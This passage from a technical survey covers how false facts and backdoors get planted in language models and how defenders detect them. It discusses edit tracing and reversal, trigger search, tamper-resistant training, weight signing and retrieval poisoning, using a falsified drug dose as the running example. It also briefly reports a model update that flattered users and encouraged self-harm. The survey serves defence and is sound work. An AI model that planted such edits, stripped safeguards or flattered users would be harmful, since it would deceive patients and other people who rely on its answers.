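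$$\rho=\frac{\|V_N^{\top}k\|}{\|k\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the candidate's key lies entirely inside the space, and a score of 0 means that no part of it does. The auditor takes the $N$ highest-scoring candidates.

That identifies the drug but not which fact about it changed. To find the question, Sun and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty before and after the edit. They measure it by the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain. Each candidate question gets the score

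$$\frac{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}.$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the entropy for "The maximum daily dose of acetaminophen is" falls from 2.0 to 0.1, the score is 19. If the entropy for a question about the drug's manufacturer falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the score is about 0.1, so the auditor would pick the dose.

On Llama-3 8B, the method recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects, and the questions it recovered had an average semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones. For this, the auditor must know the editing algorithm and have lists of candidate subjects and questions that include the right ones. Sun and colleagues also show that decoys mixed into an edit can mislead the analysis. Later fine-tuning would probably interfere as well, because the difference between the two matrices would then include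 changes unrelated to the edit.

Anyone who holds the original weights can simply restore them, so the method is useful for investigating an edit, not for repairing the model.

### Tracing an edit without the original matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, try to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix alone. They collect 600 matrices, each with a different known edit, and insert them into the model one at a time. The input is always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model can get the answer only from the matrix. They train the other weights of one layer until the model outputs each edit's planted answer. The auditor then inserts the suspect matrix and reads the output.

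For rank-one edits, this gave the right answer in 91% to 99% of cases across four models. On types of fact absent from the training edits, it succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases.

An answer such as "8,000 mg" doesn't reveal which drug the altered fact is about, or even that it is about a drug. A separate classifier predicts the fact's relation, such as "is located in" or "was created by". With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama-3 8B, compared with under 4% by chance. The auditor would still have to find the subject, but knowing the answer makes that search far smaller.

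Tracing worked about as well on some other editing methods, once trained separately on examples of each. It recovered over 99% of answers planted by MEND, and 91% of those planted by MEMIT in one model but only 66% in another. It recovered fewer than 3% of those planted by AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts its changes to directions that the model's preserved knowledge doesn't use. Youssef and colleagues attribute this failure to the planted answer being less prominent in the weights.

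The method can examine a suspect model without the original matrix, but the experiment's 600 training matrices came from editing that original. An auditor without a clean copy would have to get training matrices from someone who has one.

### Undoing an edit

The same work proposes a way to remove an edit that requires no training and no information about the fact. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

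$$\hat W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each $u_iv_i^{\top}$ is a column multiplied by a row, like a rank-one edit, and $\sigma_i$ gives its size. An edit that is large compared with the rest of the matrix should appear among the first few terms, so deleting those terms should delete the edit.

Suppose the original matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 9 to the 1. The edited matrix has 10 and 2 on its diagonal, so deleting the largest term removes the edit along with the original 1. If the edit had added only 0.5, the diagonal would be 1.5 and 2. Deleting the largest term would then remove the 2, which is sound knowledge, and leave the edit in place.

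Both problems appear in practice. The table shows the best results Youssef and colleagues got for rank-one edits by deleting up to 15 terms. They counted an original answer as restored when the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Terms deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
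| Llama-3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing a falsehood doesn't always bring back the truth. In one example, an edit changed Llama-3 8B's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the edit was reversed, the answer was the United States. If the same happened to a drug dose, the model would output a third figure that neither the attacker nor the developer had put there.

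Edits by AlphaEdit are less prominent, as in the example that added 0.5. Reversal worked best with 475 terms deleted in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of the original answers, and 2,162 deleted in Llama-3 8B, which restored 64%. Youssef and colleagues found these numbers by testing edits whose original answers they knew, so an auditor wouldn't know in advance how many terms to delete. Deleting 15 terms from rank-one-edited versions of Llama-3 8B did no visible harm on six tests of language understanding and general knowledge.

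The auditor also has to find the edited matrix. In the GPT models, a rank-one edit makes the matrix's rows unusually similar to one another, which shows which layer was edited, but in Llama-3 8B it doesn't.

Deleting terms can also hint that someone has edited a model at all. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 terms, had the models continue 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, and counted the different continuations of each passage. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama-3 8B, it was 1.36 and 1.84. Unlike the classifier, this check doesn't need a list of suspect facts. However, they report averages without a detection or false-alarm rate, and an auditor without the original matrix would have to judge what average is normal for that model.

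### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same few weights. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask keeps the weight or sets it to zero. They trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the planted one, while removing at most about 10% of the weights and keeping the model's other outputs close to those of the original.

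A single mask had to do this for thousands of edits. For the rank-one method, the team trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. If every edit relied on its own weights, a mask trained on some edits would not work on the rest.

The masks reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the test edits across three models and two editing methods (rank-one and MEMIT). The abstract's claim of over 70% on the test edits is therefore slightly too high for one of the six combinations of model and method. For kinds of fact absent from training, the mask for rank-one edits reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2.

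These percentages are based on a lenient standard, which counts an edit as reversed if the original answer is more probable than the planted one. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's for 60% to 78% of the test edits.

The result suggests that editing often suppresses the original fact without erasing it. In both models the team analysed, the edit produced a strong signal that attention in later layers amplified, while the feed-forward modules processed the original fact much as before. The mask removed most of this extra attention. This fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that edited models can return to their old answers because later attention components still carry those answers. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before making a rank-one edit, the edit's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend heavily on the weights it masks.

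The mask had a mixed effect on perplexity on ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, rank-one edits had raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama-3.2, MEMIT edits had raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

To train the mask, a defender needs the original model and a large set of edits with both the old and new answers. The trained mask can then reverse an edit in another copy of the model, even if nobody knows which fact changed. A developer who releases an open-weight model could give downloaders the mask as a repair tool. Holmov and colleagues did not test it on AlphaEdit, MEND or MALMEN, so nobody can assume that it would reverse an edit made by an unfamiliar method.

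### Facts learned from text

An edit detector that finds nothing doesn't rule out data poisoning. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves edits made through fine-tuning to future work, and the experiments on tracing, reversal and masks also covered only direct changes to the weights.

These methods may well fail on false facts that a model learned through ordinary training. They look for marks that an editing algorithm leaves, such as unusual confidence in one answer or a large rank-one term in one matrix. Ordinary training changes many layers in many small steps, which is also how the model learned its true facts. If the false text was in the pretraining data, no earlier version of the model had the fact right, so there is no change in the weights to examine and no correct answer to restore.

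The detector can still help someone who already knows that an answer is false. If it flags the fact as edited, the developer should find out who had access to the weights. If it doesn't, the training data becomes a more likely source, though the detector may have missed an edit made with a method it wasn't built to recognize.

### Searching for a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, to test whether a defender could recover the trigger.

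In most cases, poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, adopt a negative tone, label harmful messages as safe, or disparage a particular person. None of them plants a false fact, such as a wrong dose, so the results apply to knowledge manipulation only indirectly.

The defender in this scenario can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. A hospital with a model from a public hub is in a similar position.

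Hughes and colleagues first tried three searches that use gradients, which estimate how much a change in each input token would increase the unwanted behaviour. Each search starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces tokens with ones that seem to work better. None ever recovered a planted trigger, and they ended on strings that worked as general jailbreaks. Many strings can make a model misbehave, and scoring them only on misbehaviour does not favour the one an attacker planted.

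A simple look-up did better. The team added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but not that the defender would have thought to include it. The team also inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real defender wouldn't know. Trying a model's whole vocabulary would cover every single-token trigger, but some triggers are longer and others aren't words at all. Even with only 24,000 tokens, there are 576 million possible pairs, and testing them all on 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion runs.

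The count of 14 needs adjusting in both directions. Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so the look-up had little to find. In other cases, a first-place ranking meant nothing. When Qwen3-4B served as a safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also made it label harmful messages as safe. In the same model's backdoor against refusals, ordinary tokens suppressed refusals so well that the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any odd token can jailbreak it, but this doesn't identify a trigger.

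To find a backdoor that changes a fact, the defender would also have to guess which fact it changes. Checking 300 drug doses with each of 24,000 candidate tokens would take at least 7.2 million questions. This is feasible for a local model, but the search could find only single-token triggers that change a listed dose.

White-box access helped separate planted triggers from general jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the weights' influence on a behaviour, such as refusal, is to small changes in the input. Planted triggers usually reduced this sensitivity sharply, but most other strings that caused the behaviour did not. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers, though the method section gives a stricter limit of 70%. The published comparison averages the triggers over several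 kinds of backdoor, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a single model.

A defender may not need the exact trigger if similar phrases also activate the backdoor. The team trained one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the training data. A search that tries one example from each of many categories might therefore find a trigger of this kind.

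Hughes and colleagues also describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft. Models tend to memorise training text, so the scanner extracts poisoned examples from the weights, and the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. By their account, it assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, and it does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

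### Signs of tampering without a trigger

Backdoored models scored about the same as clean ones on three general tests but differed by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, and backdoors that make the model negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use such a shift as a warning.

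But they measured the shift against a model that they had fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. The defender in their scenario has no such model. A hospital that sees a TruthfulQA score of 55% can't tell whether a clean version would have scored 45%, 55% or 65%. The shift is therefore much more useful to a developer who can train a clean version than to someone who downloads the model.

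The team also tested whether removing parts of the network would disable a backdoor before damaging general abilities. This partly worked for backdoors against refusals. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge exam. For backdoors that change the tone of answers, removing half the heads reduced ability about as much as it improved safety, and removing 90% made the negative tone more frequent. The mask by Holmov and colleagues works because edits by two related methods depend on the same small part of a matrix. Backdoors learned through fine-tuning don't reliably have such a weak point.

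The table compares the main methods. Results for edits are for the rank-one method unless it names another.

| Method | Access | What the auditor must already have | Result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit classifier, *Has this Fact been Edited?* | Activations and token probabilities | A fact to check, the editing method, and about 100 labelled examples | F1 of 91–98% in two older models | With MEMIT, frequent false alarms on sound facts that share an edited fact's answer |
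| Analysis of the weight change, Sun and colleagues | Weights before and after the edit | The editing method, and candidate lists that include the right subject and question | Over 99% of subjects in Llama-3 8B | Decoys mixed into the edit |
| Tracing, Youssef and colleagues | Edited weights | The edited layer and 600 known edits by the same method | Planted answer recovered in 91–99% of cases | Under 3% for AlphaEdit |
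| Deleting the largest terms, Youssef and colleagues | Edited weights | The edited matrix and a suitable number of terms | Original answer restored in 63–94% of cases | Sometimes yields a new wrong answer; AlphaEdit edits take hundreds or thousands of deletions |
| Shared mask, Holmov and colleagues | Edited weights, and the original model for training | Thousands of edits with their old and new answers | 68–82% of unseen edits reversed, including MEMIT edits | 59% on unfamiliar kinds of fact in Llama-3.2; no test on AlphaEdit, MEND or MALMEN |
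| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | Ability to run the model on millions of prompts | The unwanted behaviour, the trigger's position, and a list that contains the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Models that many ordinary tokens can jailbreak; triggers missing from the list |

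## Can a model be protected against changes to its weights?

Someone who downloads an exact copy of a published model can check within minutes that nobody has changed its weights. Building a model that resists changes is much harder. Developers have had some success keeping open-weight models from regaining dangerous abilities, but there is almost no evidence that the same methods protect a model's factual knowledge.

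### Training against simulated tampering

Most safeguards are easy to remove from an open-weight model. With a few fine-tuning steps, an attacker can often undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that simulates such attacks during training.

The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that makes the model fail questions about hazardous biology. An inner loop then tampers with the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps on text about that subject. An outer loop measures how well the safeguard still works and adjusts the model's original weights to make the safeguard more resistant to such tampering. In the main experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times.

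If $\theta$ is the set of weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set after a simulated attack, the training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the safeguard's average failure after an attack picked at random from a set. The second is the loss of ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the model with noise.

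TAR computes the change that would improve the tampered weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted them by a fixed amount. This approximation avoids tracing how all 64 fine-tuning steps depend on the starting weights, which an exact calculation would require.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a big difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack, then quickly fell. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attack at every step.

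TAR was tested on Llama-3 8B against up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method of suppressing knowledge.

| Restricted subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, TAR |
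|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Before any attack, RMU held the biosecurity score to 31.2%, almost as low as TAR did. The difference between the two methods appeared only when somebody tampered with the models.

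The last two columns show that scores on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, a very bad tradeoff for anyone who wants correct facts. Over 10,000 general questions, that drop would mean about 1,060 more wrong answers, far more than an attacker could cause by altering ten facts.

TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the protected model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. The protected model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

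### When other researchers attacked the safeguards

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied when attackers trained only a small set of weights or used learning rates (the size of each training step) unlike those in the simulated attacks. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that two later studies, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Partly for these reasons, *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its own comparison.

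*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model comply most with harmful requests without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Under the most effective attack on each model, harmful compliance scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all 21, including five versions of Llama-3 8B with special defences. One of the five used TAR's published weights. The benchmark measures refusals, so it doesn't repeat the test on hazardous knowledge, where TAR was more successful.

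The search over settings probably explains much of the gap between the original claims and the later results. A defence can look strong against 26 fixed attacks and still fail when an attacker changes the learning rate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences added after pretraining lasted only several hundred steps. Those that lasted longer usually made the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

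*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that some training-time defences have fundamental theoretical limits, and suggests that cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture are more promising.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then screened these and returned the harmless ones to the data for the last stage of training. The stricter version removed every document the keyword filter flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

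The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the restricted questions. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own notes could therefore remove such a defence by accident.

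This is the strongest evidence that developers can build tamper resistance into a model, although the team that built the defence also chose the attacks, the models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. One of their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text than running the attack, since the dataset they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

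The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false information about biological threats as an extra safeguard. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, so planting falsehoods across a whole field seems much harder than planting one. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better, and that errors introduced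 one document at a time didn't form a coherent false belief.

### Why facts need a different kind of protection

In these experiments, the attacker tries to restore an ability that the protected model lacks. Someone who alters a drug dose is instead attacking a model that already has the right answer. Filtering the training data doesn't help here, because the developer wants the model to keep that answer. A medical model that had never read about acetaminophen would be useless for questions about its dose, and it might be easier to mislead because it would have learned no true statements that contradict the false one.

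An attacker may need thousands of good documents to restore a model's knowledge of a scientific field, but only one sentence to plant a false dose with a rank-one edit. The cost of training text, which O'Brien and colleagues hope will slow attackers down, is therefore close to zero for such an edit.

A developer could try to adapt TAR so that the inner loop edits a random fact and the outer loop adjusts the weights until such edits fail. But TAR needs a dataset that represents what it protects, and nobody has a list of everything a model should keep stating correctly. The developer would have to train on a sample of facts and hope that the protection extends to the rest.

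The formula for a rank-one edit suggests a more basic difficulty, because for almost any matrix and key it gives a new matrix that maps the key to exactly the value the editor chose. Training cannot stop the formula from working. It could only make the result less useful to the attacker, which it might do in two obvious ways.

A model could store each fact in several places, so that changing one matrix would not change the answer. Xie and colleagues found that some later attention components still carry the old fact after an edit, which hints at this kind of redundancy. An attacker could respond by editing more layers.

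Alternatively, training could make the keys of different subjects overlap, so that an edit to one drug also damaged the answers about others. According to the formula, with an overlap of 90%, the outputs for the other drugs would move by 90% of the change made for the first, and someone would soon notice. But a developer who corrected an outdated dose would cause the same damage, because an honest correction and a malicious edit use the same formula.

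A developer can block an attacker's changes and still allow legitimate ones only if it has something the attacker lacks, such as the private key in the proposal by Youssef and colleagues. A simpler solution is to store an unprotected copy securely, correct that copy, and repeat the protective training before each release. This would work for the developer but not for a hospital that has only the protected model and wants to update it.

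### Direct tests against knowledge edits

A search found no published tests of resistance to knowledge edits, although some may exist. In 2024, Chen and colleagues called for research on models' intrinsic robustness to such edits. A year later, Youssef and colleagues wrote that few studies had addressed countermeasures, and that most of those treated the problem as classifying facts as edited or unedited. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious edits in detail, but the mitigations it discusses are detecting and reversing them.

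On the benchmark, undefended models differ in how easily they can be edited. The table shows the share of questions on which each model gave the planted answer after editing. Before editing, the share was between 21% and 24%.

| Model | Rank-one edit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.1% | 72.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Llama-3 resisted MEMIT best but hardly resisted the rank-one edit, while Mistral resisted the rank-one edit better than MEMIT. No model did best against both methods, so the differences more likely reflect how well each method suits each model than how hard each model is to edit in general, and an attacker can try both methods.

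The closest thing to a defence is the mask by Holmov and colleagues, which made most rank-one edits fail when applied before the edit. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the mask. That attacker could try editing a different layer or, if the original model was public, could restore the weights the mask had removed.

Most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to try other changes, including low-rank ones, as attacks on tamper-resistant models. A rank-one edit has the lowest rank a change can have, and the editor calculates it directly instead of training the weights step by step. A model's resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence that it would resist a single edit.

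### What a hash and a signature prove

A user who can't prevent changes to a model can still detect them by checking its files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit almost certainly gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, so two different files have about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of matching by accident, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a match on purpose.

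A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The full check has four steps:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the finished weight file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key and publishes the signature with the file.
3. The user downloads both and calculates the file's hash again.
4. The user checks the signature against this new hash, using the developer's public key.

If the check succeeds, the user has the file that the holder of the private key signed. A hash without a signature is weaker because an attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A signature protects the user only if the public key is genuine, because a user who gets the key from the attacker's website will verify the attacker's file.

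An auditor can use a hash to detect that a model's file has changed without having to guess which fact the attacker chose. Guessing that fact was almost hopeless for an auditor who could only ask the model questions. Han and colleagues suggest hashing either all the weights or a subset. An ordinary computer can usually hash a 16-gigabyte model in about a minute, so there is little reason to hash only a subset. A check of a random tenth of the matrices would have only a one-in-ten chance of including the matrix changed by a rank-one edit.

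A successful signature check does not show that the published model was sound. If someone poisoned the training data, or an employee edited the weights before signing, the signature will be valid even though the model gives the wrong dose. The check also covers only the files the developer signed, so it can't rule out a false statement in the system prompt or in a retrieved document.

A signature also can't show what a remote service is running. A company can give its customers a properly signed file and answer their questions with a different model. To detect this, a customer would have to compare the service's answers with the signed model's, and the available tests would probably miss a single altered fact.

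### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

Many people use a version of a model that someone has fine-tuned or compressed by quantization for good reasons. Both changes alter the hash, so the original developer's signature check will fail even on a copy with no malicious changes.

A user can check some changes by repeating them. If a compression program always gives the same result, anyone can download the signed original, run the program, and compare the hashes. A user can also recreate a merged model, which combines the weights of several models, if its creator published the exact recipe. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, because the user needs the training data and small differences in hardware or software can change the final weights.

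Merging can also pass on part of an edit. Suppose someone averages an edited model with a clean copy of the same model. The merged matrix is

$$\tfrac12(W+\Delta W)+\tfrac12W=W+\tfrac12\Delta W,$$

so it contains half the edit. Whether half is enough to change the answer would depend on how strong the edit was.

Whoever makes a new version of a model can sign it and include the hash of the version it came from. A user can then follow the chain back to the original developer and see who was responsible for each step. But the signatures only identify who made the changes. A fine-tuner who also altered a dose the model gives could sign the result as "adapted to radiology reports", and every signature would still be valid.

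Casper and colleagues review three other ways to establish where a model came from. None was designed to find an altered fact, and each has a weakness here:

- **Watermarks** are patterns or behaviours that a developer builds into the weights to identify the model. Fine-tuning, merging or quantization can make current ones undetectable. A more durable watermark would have the opposite problem, since it would probably survive a knowledge edit too and make the edited model look genuine.
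- **Heritage tests** compare the weights of two models to judge whether one descends from the other. Covering a whole hub such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and merged models remain an unsolved case. A model with one edited fact is almost identical to its parent, so a heritage test should correctly name the parent and reveal nothing about the edit.
- **Proof of training** uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a stated process, for example that certain data was left out. This could cover tampering during training, which a signature on the finished file does not. The computation is currently far too expensive for models with billions of weights, and a proof that a developer used a particular dataset would not show that the dataset was true.

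Few developers report using any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training or of methods for tracing a model's origin. Only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with it. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them, but a hospital choosing a model can't rely on undocumented protection.

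### Change records, tests and clinical review

Besides hashing, Han and colleagues recommend an immutable history in which every fine-tuning run or update adds a new record. A model would have to pass automated medical tests before an update was accepted, and a certain number of people with clinical backgrounds would have to verify its quality.

Including the previous record's hash in each new record can make such a history hard to falsify. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. The history would then give an investigator evidence of who changed the model and when, which the weights can't provide. It would not stop someone from making a harmful change and recording a harmless reason for it.

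Sampling is also a problem for tests done before an update. Suppose 20 clinicians each ask the model about 50 facts drawn from a list of 20,000 important ones, with no fact covered twice. If an attacker has altered one fact on the list, there is a 5% chance that one of the clinicians will ask about it.

Automated tests are more promising because software can run all 20,000 questions before and after every update. Clinicians would then need to read only the answers that had changed. If an update to a hospital's discharge letters also changed the maximum dose of acetaminophen, the change would show up, provided that the list included a question about the dose and the model gave the false answer to it. The comparison also relies on the earlier version being correct.

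Han and colleagues state that nobody has extensively validated hashes or an immutable history in large, practical deployments. They add that comparing hashes would require a dedicated tracking system and would be a challenge for regulators. Hashing itself is well established, but it is untested whether hospitals, model hubs and developers would keep accurate records and act when a check failed.

### Models whose weights stay private

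*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users of a closed model have no access to its weights or internal states, so they can't carry out the attacks that tamper resistance is meant to stop. Protecting the weights then depends on access control and on the honesty of the people who have access.

A provider can limit who may write to the weights, require two people to approve each change, and have every server check the model against a signed hash before loading it. These measures make it harder for one employee to alter a fact unnoticed. They fail if the same person can edit the weights and sign the result, or if the people who approve changes don't review them closely. Keeping the weights private also doesn't protect against changes elsewhere in the system, such as the altered system prompts in the Grok incidents.

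Some providers let customers fine-tune a private model through an online service. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can write training examples that get past the provider's checks for harmful data. A false drug dose in a set of medical notes would be even harder to catch, because it looks like ordinary medical text. The false dose would normally affect only that customer's model, but thousands of patients may use an application built on it.

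A closed provider can withdraw a model once somebody discovers a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would have stayed in use.

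Customers can't inspect any of these internal controls. A provider could publish the hash of its weights, but nobody outside the company could calculate the hash of the model that answers their questions. A hospital that uses an open-weight model can check that its file matches the published one, but it still has to trust the people who made the model. If it uses a closed model, it has to trust the provider both to have made the model properly and to be running the unaltered weights.

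## Can a model be protected against false text, in training and in use?

Neither signatures nor tamper resistance can stop a model from learning a false dose of acetaminophen in training or reading one on a retrieved page. Some defences against false pages have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only while false documents are a small enough minority. Filters that judge a text by how it is written catch spam and planted instructions much better than plausible false statements.

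### Filtering the training data

A developer can start by choosing sources carefully. Training a medical model on drug labels, clinical guidelines and textbooks keeps out a false dose that someone posts on an unknown website. It doesn't keep out text that strangers add to a reputable page, such as the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in stored web pages. It also fails if an attacker buys a domain after the developer has approved it. Storing a hash of each approved page would reveal any changes the attacker made, but a legitimate correction would also change the hash.

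Deduplication removes repeated text, so an attacker gains little by posting one false sentence thousands of times. But it can help an attacker who rewords the sentence each time. Suppose a corpus states the correct dose 90 times and a false one 10 times, and 80 of the correct statements are copies of the same leaflet on different pharmacy sites. Deduplication reduces those 80 to one, which leaves 11 correct statements. If the attacker worded all 10 false statements differently, all 10 remain, and the false share rises from 10% to 48%. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, raising the false share from 10% to 50% increased the rate of false answers from under 10% to about 30%.

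Anomaly filters score documents for signs of low quality, such as abuse, long repetitions, or wording that a language model rates as very improbable. Churina and colleagues point out that existing filters are designed to catch spam and toxicity, not plausible contradictions of established facts. The false sentence "Adults may take up to 8,000 mg a day" has the same grammar, length and tone as a sentence giving the correct limit, so a filter that measures those features will treat both alike.

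Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter that rejects text if GPT-2 assigns it too low a probability. The filter missed every passage they used from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents for retrieval, but only 6% of the false medical passages they had generated from a template. These passages were meant for retrieval. A developer could run the same filter on training data, but it would probably have the same trouble with fluent text.

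Later training on clean text can weaken a falsehood that got past the filters. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of the planted preferences for particular companies. It's unclear whether a false drug dose would fade in the same way. A repair may also be incomplete, since the repaired model that Tian and Rizoiu tested answered direct questions correctly but still played their game no better than chance.

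A developer can also check a list of important facts during an update. Churina and colleagues compared the model's internal scores for the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the false one. Each point of difference multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. When 10% of the training versions were false, the correct answer's score was 3 to 4 points higher on average in the late layers. At 50% it was about 1.5 points lower, and when every version was false it was about 7.3 points lower.

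A shrinking lead could warn the developer before the answers change. Answers can flip suddenly, so the developer would have to check often, and the check would cover only the facts on the list. Copying internal states from a clean version of the model restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers, but a developer who still has the clean version can discard the update instead.

### How a false page displaces what the model learned

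A retriever usually turns the question and every stored passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. This calculation doesn't account for whether a passage is true. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of two passages, one placing Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. Both are about the mountain's location, so both match the question "Where is Mount Everest located?" The paper concludes that a defence at the retrieval stage can't stop the false passage, and that the stage that writes the answer has to deal with it.

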